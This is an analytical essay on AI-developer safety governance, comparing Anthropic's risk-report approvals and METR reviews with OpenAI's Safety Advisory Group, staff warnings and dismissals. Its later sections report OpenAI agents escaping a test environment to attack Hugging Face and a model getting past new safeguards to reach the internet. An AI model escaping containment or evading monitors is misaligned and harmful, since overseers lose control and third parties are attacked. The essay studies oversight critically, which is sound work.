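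The policy does not say what happens if the chief executive and the RSO disagree. If either can refuse, the arrangement resembles the earlier example in which either of two reviewers can stop a restart. However, Amodei's and Kaplan's errors are likely to be correlated, because they read the same report, helped found the same company and presumably both own shares in it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026.

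### When the Board and the Trust must approve

Approval by two executives has one exception. Both the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report if what Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to go ahead. For example, Anthropic might find that a model could help a team make a biological weapon, but argue that selling it would add little danger because a rival's model could already do the same.

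A stronger check makes sense here, because every developer can justify releasing a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals. When Anthropic relies on marginal risk because it thinks the industry as a whole imposes a high risk, it must also describe how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to warn the public.

The exception does not apply if the report concludes that the risk is low in absolute terms. The policy does not name the person who decides whether marginal risk played a "major role". However, the RSO interprets the policy, and he and the chief executive receive the report first. A researcher who thinks the absolute risk is higher than the draft claims may therefore also be disputing whether the two executives should decide alone.

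Since April 2026, the Trust can also request an external review, must approve the reviewers, and receives regular briefings, according to Anthropic's policy updates page (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* noted that the Trust had not requested a review of the August 2026 report, and said that he would request one next time if he were a trustee.

### Internal feedback without a right to a reply

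Sending the feedback upward fixes one weakness in the chemical company's process, where the safety officer could leave the sixth engineer's objection out of the summary. But the policy does not specify whether the executives, the Board and the Trust receive the comments verbatim. If the drafters summarise the comments, they could easily soften an objection without meaning to.

When a researcher thinks a test understated a model's abilities, Anthropic's policy says only that the company may use the feedback to improve the report. It does not guarantee the explanation that NASA owes a dissenter or the independent panel that the NRC provides. Anthropic may often answer its critics anyway, since researchers usually want to fix a flawed test, but staff would need a right to a reply mainly when managers preferred not to give one.

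In version 2.0 of the policy, released in October 2024, Anthropic introduced internal critique of its assessments of what models could do and how well the safeguards worked. It also added advice from outside experts. Anthropic was then promising not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so a critic who showed that a model had passed a threshold and lacked the required safeguards had shown that the company could not go ahead.

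The February 2026 rewrite dropped that promise. Anthropic now explains in each report whether it believes a model's benefits justify its risks. A critic can prove that the draft understates the risk and still lose the argument about the benefits. This makes it harder to tell whether the executives considered an objection and decided the benefits outweighed it, or ignored it, so a written reply would be more useful now than in 2024.

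Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team has the job of criticising the company's risk assessments, including its argument that its models are safe. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, said that Anthropic gave it a draft of the team's review of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had also published an internal review with its pilot sabotage report in 2025, which let outsiders read criticism from inside the company. The policy does not require either practice, so Anthropic could choose to stop them.

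### Who can read the whole report

Before July 2026, Anthropic had to share the unredacted report with all staff who had regular security clearance. Version 3.4 requires it to share that report with at least 200 employees, while other staff with regular clearance get a minimally redacted version. Anthropic said some information is important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to circulate widely, especially as the company grows. This concern is reasonable because those details could help a competitor or a thief.

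Yet Anthropic also counts on these readers as a check. Employees who have seen the full report are supposed to be able to raise concerns if the public version leaves out something important.

Two hundred readers should be enough to catch a serious flaw if they are independent. If each had a 2 percent chance of noticing the flaw and reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 percent. But if most of them work on the same models and trust the same tests, they may all miss it. The policy does not specify who chooses the readers or whether any must come from outside the teams that built and assessed the models. A rule about how readers are chosen would probably matter more than raising their number to 300.

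### Reporting a breach

Staff can report a possible breach of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose among several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a Board member. In March 2026 Anthropic published an updated procedure that added reporting channels and let employees ask informally whether something might be a breach.

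Anthropic has to investigate each report and document what it finds. The Board gets a quarterly update that includes unsubstantiated reports, and it hears promptly of any substantiated breach that creates a material safety risk. The company promises to protect people from retaliation for making reports.

These are good protections against an officer who suppresses complaints, but they cover only breaches of the policy, not disagreements with a decision. An employee can report Anthropic for skipping the internal feedback, but if Anthropic collects the feedback and then approves a report that the employee thinks is badly wrong, it may have followed every rule. Anthropic's policy has no equivalent of the NRC's programme for differing opinions.

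An employee can also go public. Anthropic says it will not use non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of a company, in a way that discourages current or former staff from raising safety concerns. It does not mention confidentiality agreements in this promise, the kind OceanGate used to sue David Lochridge after he complained to a regulator. A former employee could probably say that a risk report was wrong but might not be free to reveal the evidence.

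### The terms of external review

Outside reviewers do not depend on Anthropic for promotion, so they can be franker than its employees. Anthropic says it is working towards regular, public reviews of its risk reports but describes the practice as an experiment. It must commission a review if the Trust asks. It must also commission one if it concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automated AI research and the public report omits information an outsider would need to judge the risk. The RSO, the chief executive, the Board and the Trust can each declare that a report has such gaps.

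In a full review, reviewers receive the report with few or no redactions. They assess its evidence and reasoning, explain any disagreements, and say whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They can publish anything except confidential information.

The timing of the outside review is a weakness. Anthropic sends outside reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the Board and the Trust, and by then the two executives have normally approved it. The reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Their objections can still persuade Anthropic to change course, but the executives will have made their decision before hearing them. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the Board and the Trust examine a report, and may require this later.

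### METR's disagreements with Anthropic

METR has provided most of the outside criticism. It relies on donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to their models, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that two earlier Claude models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage. For the later report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. The report changed during the review, so METR (2026) examined two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the newer one.

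A sharper disagreement followed in May. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 risk report that there was very little catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, automating research and development. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) updated its original review to account for planned changes to the report, and the updated version still contained this criticism.

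METR criticised the argument, which does not mean it thought the risk was high. Even so, Anthropic's policy did not require the executives to reconsider their approval or explain why they were keeping it.

The terms of METR's work have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined part of the August report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, using only Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but these terms protected the review less than Anthropic's policy provides for in a full external review. METR expected different terms in future.

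On 5 November METR published two more documents. One was *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which METR had seen the private version of the August report and extensive internal data. METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, and it said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reported. The review came out 113 days after 15 July, the date the report described, when Anthropic's next risk report was not far off.

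### A threshold that needs interpretation

Anthropic's policy can require an external review depending on how much AI is speeding up the company's research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also crosses the threshold if three conditions hold: AI capabilities are improving at twice the previous rate, or Anthropic expects them to; automation plausibly explains much of the increase; and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

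Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally gains a factor of 3 each year from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better methods, for a combined factor of 9. At double the rate, it would gain a factor of about 9², or 81, in a year. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate.

METR's other document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, it estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra,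 who thought Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The estimate is close to the threshold and the uncertainty is wide, so the data alone cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic might also choose a different period for comparison. The policy makes the RSO responsible for judgement calls on interpretation. If he decides that the company has not crossed the threshold, a review of his decision is compulsory only if the Trust requests it.

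In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a previous version of the threshold had been crossed, and that doing so required more subjective assessments than it would like. In July it clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools only offset a slowdown that had other causes. The change was defensible because Anthropic wanted to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the Board approves them after consulting the Trust, so an outside body should probably decide whether Anthropic has crossed a threshold that triggers outside review.

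### Redactions and METR's independence

Readers cannot fully check METR's work, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it described the important evidence it could not discuss.

McCandlish, who now leads much of Anthropic's safety work, defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic had given METR complete independence to reach them. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood in relation to the policy.

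His point about other developers is good, since publishing the methods could increase the risk METR was warning about. The commercial reason is less persuasive, because it would justify hiding evidence whether or not publication was dangerous. The post does not say how many of the redactions had only a commercial purpose.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges was responding to Amodei's promise to embed evaluators in the company, but the criticism also applies to METR's reviews. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Anthropic's rules exclude reviewers who are related to its employees, live with them or are in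 a romantic relationship with them, but not reviewers who are friends with them or work in the same building.

Gyges is right that METR has no authority to stop a model's release. The concern about independence is also fair, but METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, including over the central claim of a risk report. Friendship might still affect which questions METR asks or how much weight it gives an Anthropic researcher's explanation. A second reviewer without such ties would reduce that risk, and the policy already allows several reviewers.

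### An annual review of procedure

About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it has kept the policy's main procedural promises. Under the policy, this review does not concern "substantive outcomes". Like the chemical company's internal auditors, the reviewers could check that staff gave feedback and that it reached the Board, but they would not usually judge whether the feedback was right.

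Checking procedure can still uncover substantive problems. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found it had finished some tests three days late, which hardly matters. It also found that some tests had not used basic techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. Omitting these techniques can make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it is. Anthropic concluded that all the lapses posed minimal risk.

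### The case for the policy and the case against

Anthropic changed its policy because it thought that a developer that paused alone might make the world less safe, because more careless companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also found that fixed lists of future safeguards were too rigid. These are serious reasons for flexibility, but flexibility makes the judgement of the people who approve the reports more important.

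GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, took a mixed view in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thought that admitting constraints was better than retaining commitments the company would not follow. It valued the risk reports for making Anthropic more transparent, but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. Mowshowitz was harsher and argued that the policy depends on trust because Anthropic can change it at any time. Changes need the Board's approval, but no outside body can refuse them.

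Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which the critic Nathan Calvin objected that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed safety decisions that had cost the company money. For example, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks.

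On 30 November Amodei announced further precautions. Anthropic had postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times reported that he had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. He said no safety incident had caused the delay in training.

These decisions suggest that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up speed or revenue for safety. They are weak evidence about how the company treats dissent, because the chief executive favoured caution himself. A better test would be a case where staff or reviewers wanted to delay a model and both executives wanted to go ahead.

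In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposed legislation whose requirements would include risk assessment, testing and auditing. He does not claim that companies can be trusted to check themselves. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* supported independent audits of risk reports but asked who would conduct them and who would decide whether a report was good enough. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the RSO usually make that decision now.

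## OpenAI: the Safety Advisory Group and staff who disagreed

Anthropic names the two people who approve its risk assessments, while OpenAI gets its advice from a group of its own leaders called the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The SAG recommends the safeguards a model needs, the chief executive accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The SAG's chair has the final say on what the group recommends, which could weaken the advantage a group should have over one officer in bringing out disagreement. In 2026, current and former employees accused OpenAI of dismissing safety concerns or discouraging people from raising them, which the company disputes.

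### How a recommendation reaches the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the rules for risks of "severe harm", which means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it could significantly increase an existing risk, and the Critical threshold if it could create a new kind of threat.

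A model that OpenAI wants to release goes through these steps:

1. OpenAI tests the model with automated evaluations, and staff put the results into a Capabilities Report for the SAG.
2. The SAG decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the evidence is unclear, it can recommend deeper research, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside evaluators.
3. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff compile a Safeguards Report. It covers the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguards against each of them, how well those safeguards work and the risk that remains.
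4. The SAG judges whether the safeguards are sufficient. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stronger safeguards or different conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.
6. The Board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand information. The Board can reverse it.

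The SAG's early decisions may matter as much as its final recommendation. It approves the threat models, which describe how an ability could cause severe harm, and decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. If it wrongly concludes that a model is below the High threshold, staff do not have to write a Safeguards Report, and the chief executive may never learn that there was a risk to accept.

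The SAG may also ask outside experts for opinions on the evidence, which it considers along with its other material. The framework gives these experts no separate route to the chief executive or the Board, who may therefore see a second assessment only as part of the SAG's own.

OpenAI tells the SAG to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible while still reducing the risk. This should prevent some needless delays, but it also means that the people judging safety have to consider the company's schedule, which the Columbia investigators did not want NASA's technical authority to do.

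### Many members, one recommendation

OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or a delegate, appoints the SAG's chair and its members, whom it can reappoint after their one-year terms. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, and so could recommend releasing a model even if five of seven members wanted to delay it.

OpenAI promises to document the SAG's decision and reasoning, but the framework does not require a record of minority views or of how many members agreed. It also does not require the SAG to send a dissenting member's reasons to the chief executive. The SAG may do these things anyway, but if it does not, its chair can leave a dissent out of the advice as easily as the chemical company's safety officer could.

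A simple calculation suggests how much information this could waste. Suppose the SAG has seven members (an invented number), each of whom independently spots 80 percent of hazards. A majority vote would miss about 3 percent of hazards, while a chair who ignored everyone else would miss 20 percent. The real difference is probably smaller, because the chair presumably listens to the other members and they all read the same reports. But the chief executive cannot tell from a single recommendation whether the members were unanimous or split four to three.

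OpenAI uses one-year terms to bring fresh perspectives into the group, and a new member has no earlier judgement to defend. But the terms also make it easy to lose a critic quietly, because the leadership can appoint someone else when the year ends instead of dismissing a member who objects too often.

The framework also lets the leadership decide without the SAG's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". This would help if OpenAI needed to withdraw a dangerous model within the hour, but the provision is not limited to emergencies or to cautious decisions. If the chief executive released a model before the SAG had finished its review, there would be no SAG recommendation to override.

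Employees have some protection against a misleading summary because they can ask for summaries of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An engineer who ran a test could then notice if the SAG had misunderstood it. Employees can also raise concerns about how OpenAI implements the framework, whereas Anthropic's formal reporting procedure covers breaches of its policy. OpenAI says it will investigate possible violations, but it does not promise a written answer or an independent panel to employees who disagree with a judgement.

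The two companies also differ in who must approve a decision justified by the danger of a competitor's model. At Anthropic, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report that relies heavily on this argument. OpenAI can relax its safeguards if another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. The announcement would let outsiders object, but OpenAI's framework does not require the Board's approval, so the decision stays with the leadership that would benefit from the release.

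### Which rules apply now

The current framework dates from 15 April 2025. In a post on 28 May 2026, OpenAI said it "remains the foundation" of how the company manages the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same day to meet new legal requirements, referred readers to the appendix of the April 2025 framework for details of who decides on a release.

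In August, OpenAI promised to revise the framework, after its models had attacked another company and it had found that a new model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework and needed an approach that extended beyond the current one.

OpenAI had apparently not replaced its April 2025 Preparedness Framework by early November. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the Critical threshold, and linked to that framework. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was still working on a framework to codify its new training practices. The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* page between 7 October and 9 November include an updated Model Spec, which describes how models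 should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. The SAG's powers and appointment rules therefore appear to be those of 2025.

This delay is awkward because OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. On 18 August, OpenAI said that many Astra workloads were paused but that some training and evaluation met its new requirements. This was not clearly a breach, because OpenAI had not yet concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It later announced that conclusion and described the safeguards in the same post.

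The rule does not specify where OpenAI must publish the standard, so a post may satisfy it. But someone who wants to argue that a model falls short needs to know which text binds the company. The SAG also reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation. If OpenAI sets its most important requirements in posts, staff may find it harder to tell whether anyone reviewed them in the same way.

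### Would a veto help?

One obvious reform is to let the SAG's chair block a release. The chief executive could then no longer overrule a warning simply because a competitor was about to launch a better model. The chair would also have a stronger reason to examine the evidence closely, because the decision would clearly be the chair's.

The best argument against giving an adviser a veto is that it changes who gets the job. A chief executive has little reason to avoid a strict adviser whose advice is optional. If the adviser could stop the company's main product for three months, the chief executive would have good reason to look for someone more agreeable. This could happen without bad faith, because there is usually a respectable candidate who thinks the risks are lower.

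Suppose a strict chair recognises 80 percent of hazards and a lenient one recognises 50 percent. Without a veto, the leadership appoints the strict chair and heeds three-quarters of the warnings, so the company stops 60 percent of hazards. With a veto, the company would stop 80 percent under the strict chair but only 50 percent under the lenient one. If *s* is the probability that the leadership still appoints the strict chair, the veto helps when

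80*s* + 50(1 − *s*) > 60,

which means when *s* is greater than one-third. These figures are invented, but the comparison shows why the appointment rule matters. A veto does little good if the chief executive chooses the person who holds it and can choose someone else a year later.

The reply is therefore a better argument against adding a veto to the present system than against vetoes in general. The Board's Safety and Security Committee could appoint the chair for several years, and only the committee could remove that person. Naval Reactors put one admiral in charge for eight-year terms, longer than most schedule disputes last. Directors may also prefer an agreeable chair, but a delayed launch would affect them less directly than it affects the people responsible for the product.

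A smaller change would avoid much of the problem. If the SAG's chair or any two of its members objected, the release could wait 14 days while the committee read the objection and the chief executive's written answer. The leadership would then have less reason to look for a lenient chair, because an unjustified objection would delay the release by 14 days at most. The rule would also have to apply when the leadership acted without the SAG, or the leadership could bypass the group to avoid the delay.

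### Dividing the work on preparedness

The SAG depends on other people for its evidence. Under the original rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, a Preparedness team carried out research, evaluations, monitoring and forecasting, and compiled the results in regular reports to the SAG. The team's head could therefore also shape the advice before the chief executive saw it.

That post has changed hands often. The first head, Aleksander Madry, moved to other research in July 2024. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela succeeded him and left the role in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic. The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reports that chief executive Sam Altman called him "by far the best candidate" and said the two would make changes across the company. Scandinaro wrote that there was a lot of work to do and not much time.

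Some knowledge of earlier disputes is lost each time the head changes. A new head can read an old report but may not know that a biologist had doubted one of its tests and then dropped the objection. This is another reason to record minority views, so that they remain available after the people involved have moved on.

The 2025 framework does not name a team to bring everything together. Instead, the SAG works with the leader of OpenAI's safety organisation. The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the head of preparedness and the head of safety systems separately among the people who can propose changes to it. A company with this structure can easily divide preparedness further, with separate owners for biology, cybersecurity and self-improvement.

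Dividing the work has advantages. A virologist probably understands a biological test better than a general manager does, and no single head could keep all three subjects from reaching the SAG. The person handling a warning about biology would also not have to handle a cybersecurity emergency at the same time.

If one owner checks biology and another checks cybersecurity, each hazard still has only one assessor. If the biology owner misses 20 percent of biological hazards, even an excellent cybersecurity owner will not catch them. To get a second opinion, OpenAI would need a second person to examine the same evidence, preferably someone who did not help design the tests.

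The division could also hide dangers that arise from a combination of abilities. In its framework, OpenAI gives the example of a model that is good at cyberattacks and can work for long periods without human direction. Such a model might get past the systems that contain and monitor it, and OpenAI could then lose its ability to track all the other risks. If two owners each independently spot their half of such a danger with probability 0.8, both halves reach the SAG only 64 percent of the time, and somebody in the SAG still has to connect them. At Credit Suisse, one team set the limits for Archegos and another set the margins, which made it easier for each to wait for the other.

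There are options between one powerful head and several isolated owners. Each owner could send a signed assessment directly to the SAG, while one person wrote an overview and attached the assessments unedited. Owners could also review one another's reports. A cybersecurity specialist reviewing a biology report would miss some of the biology but might notice that a test measured only what the model did when it was behaving well.

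### The warnings about monitoring

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Months earlier, according to a New York Times report reprinted by DT Next, two employees had emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures in response.

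OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri answered that the company was committed to safety, took reports and concerns seriously and had internal channels for them. He said the company recognised "a need to move faster" on security. In the published report, he did not deny that the emails existed or explain why the executives had answered as they did.

There is good evidence that the employees gave a warning and that executives cited the release schedule, because the newspaper's reporters saw messages. The evidence that nothing changed is weaker, because it comes from employees who spoke anonymously. OpenAI's own account supports the substance of their complaint. In August, the company wrote that it had concentrated its monitoring on what it considered the riskiest work and had not applied it to every training run or test in which models used tools. Better monitoring might not have stopped the attack,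 however, because someone would still have had to see an alert and act on it quickly enough.

Published accounts do not establish whether the SAG ever heard the warning. Employees told the newspaper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the daily decisions about security. The framework allows for reviews during development, but it is built mainly around deployments, and the ordinary process starts when OpenAI has a model to deploy and test results to send to the SAG. These employees were worried about the tests themselves. An employee could raise that concern through OpenAI's internal channels, but had no obvious way to put it on the SAG's agenda.

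After the attack, OpenAI changed how it responds to problems its monitors find. Automated systems now examine what a model does during training and testing with tools. If they find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the work unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

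This is a good rule because it makes stopping the default. The people who want to continue have to show that it is safe, which reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers faced. Junior staff don't have to persuade an executive before work stops. The monitoring took substantial computing power, about 20 percent as much as the work it checked, by OpenAI's estimate.

DT Next reported that in September OpenAI's latest model got past the new safeguards and reached the internet, and that a review found earlier cases that nobody had detected. An automatic rule helps only when the monitor raises an alarm, so OpenAI still needs to hear from employees who think the monitor is set up to check the wrong things.

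Outside researchers had similar trouble getting attention. In July the security company Hacktron told OpenAI it had found a way into OpenAI's systems. Stuckey wrote that it was "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, but later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. In September another group reported a flaw that could expose a user's private chats. The report sat in OpenAI's official programme until one of the researchers contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who responded well. OpenAI fixed that flaw, but a reporting channel that works only for people with contacts inside the company will miss other people's warnings.

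### The dismissal of three safety researchers

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni around the end of September 2026. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the non-profit evaluator, during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Balesni had worked on alignment tests and on an agreement between companies to keep their models monitorable.

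Monitorability here means being able to follow a model's reasoning well enough to notice if it plans something harmful. The three argue that monitorability is getting worse in the most advanced models, and that developers should not reduce it further while they depend on it for safety. Some ways of building a better model could reduce it, so their work could put them at odds with people who wanted to move faster.

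The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures and broken the company's trust. Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied a week later in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to the SAG, the Safety and Security Committee and another advisory council. The next day OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

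| Question | The researchers' account | OpenAI's public account |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | Balesni believes it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests | They mishandled sensitive information |
| Were the rules clear? | OpenAI was still writing policies for the Hugging Face investigation while it was under way | They broke clear policies |
| Was their contact with outsiders proper? | It was part of their jobs, and Balesni kept his managers informed | It has not publicly linked the dismissals to contact with METR |

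Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Korbak said OpenAI had told him verbally, not in writing, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. Wang said the reason she heard was that she had accessed an executive's email.

In the letter, Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI had given Wang access to that inbox for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked IT to remove it, but IT did not. She then accidentally opened a sensitive email and told the executive within minutes. Balesni says he removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them and that directors and senior executives knew about his work. All three deny leaking information for a press article about Astra, which they say damaged their own project.

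OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it has not published the evidence. Employers often have legal and privacy reasons for saying little about a dismissal, so the lack of published evidence does not show that the accusation is false. But a company that had fired people for their opinions would probably make the same general statement. A letter and a recording settled this question at OceanGate, but here the public has two incompatible accounts and cannot check either.

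Misconduct and dissent can also occur together. A safety researcher might break a rule about sharing documents because official channels are slow, and a company might enforce that rule more strictly against an employee it considers troublesome. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated other employees who shared similar material with outsiders. If it usually gave them a warning, the dismissals would look more like retaliation.

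The Safety and Security Committee could examine that without making anything public. Under the framework, it can require information from the leadership for its oversight. It could compare the three cases with earlier ones, interview the researchers and tell staff whether it agreed with the decision. It would be a better judge than the SAG, whose members depend on the leadership for their appointments.

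Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees may become more cautious. Korbak and colleagues write that former colleagues are now afraid to work in ways that were normal a month earlier. They are interested parties, and fear is hard to measure from outside. But the effect is plausible, because an employee who does not know which conversation with METR led to a dismissal may decide to have fewer of them. OpenAI could reduce this effect by publishing precise rules about what staff can share and with whom, as the three recommend, without conceding that it had treated them unfairly.

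The letter also contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. Its writers say that until the dismissals, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly, and they mention a petition about pacing AI development that 394 OpenAI employees signed. This openness is compatible with the two employees' account of their emails, because a company can let people speak freely and still do nothing about what they say. But employees who expect speaking up to have no effect may eventually stop doing it, as many did in the research on silence at work.

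The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with METR. That has not happened. In November the company signed agreements to give METR and three other outside evaluators access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that staff concerns can change a decision at the company. DT Next reported that OpenAI said on 28 September that it would not release the model, citing security concerns its researchers had raised.

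The company gave up the launch of its newest model before it could have harmed the public, while competitors were releasing theirs. A leadership that cared only about speed could have added a few restrictions and launched anyway. The decision was also consistent with the company's earlier pauses in training.

The timing limits what it shows about the period before July. By late September OpenAI had admitted to one serious attack and several further incidents, and journalists and politicians were watching the company closely. Executives who heard a warning at that point knew what had happened after the last one. The two employees who wrote about monitoring had to persuade people who had not yet seen OpenAI's models attack anyone. A safety process has to work in those conditions too, because a dissenting assessment is hardly needed once everyone agrees that the danger is real.

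It is also unclear how OpenAI reached the decision. The SAG may have recommended against release and the leadership may have agreed, in which case the process worked as designed. Or senior executives may have heard the researchers' concerns and decided by themselves. A published summary of the SAG's recommendation, including any disagreement, would let outsiders tell which happened and would show staff that an objection had made a difference. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but makes no similar promise in the framework for models it decides not to deploy.

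OpenAI held back only part of the same generation. It published safety documentation for GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October, and its website presents a model called GPT-6.1 Sol. This could mean that the SAG and the leadership judged each model on its own results, as they are supposed to under the framework.

In a lawsuit that the state filed in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that OpenAI's culture put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and counted the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. No court has yet tested these allegations. If the lawsuit proceeds, it could force OpenAI to hand over internal documents. The emails about monitoring and the replies to them may then become public in full, along with any record of whether the SAG saw them.

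## Internal audit, embedded evaluators and legal duties at AI developers

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the executives who decide whether to release a model also have a large say in how the company assesses it. Their boards could get a second view from internal auditors who report to the board instead of to management, and another from outside evaluators working in the company's offices. Governments can require audits and reporting channels, and can protect staff who object. Most of these measures make it harder to hide a disagreement or punish a dissenter, but they rarely oblige anyone to answer the objection.

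### The argument for internal audit

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argued that AI developers should adopt internal audit, an ordinary corporate practice, instead of devising their own substitute. He expected internal auditors to identify ineffective risk management practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risk, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers.

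The contact point would help the chemical company's engineer, who could otherwise report her doubts about the weld only to the safety officer. It might also have helped the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about poor monitoring. An auditor would have had less reason than the executives to care about the release date. The auditor could have checked which tests the monitors covered and reported the findings to the board.

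Studies of other companies associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and higher financial performance. They don't establish that internal audit causes these benefits, since well-run companies may be more willing to pay for good auditors. Schuett knew of no earlier study of the benefits and limits of internal audit at frontier AI developers.

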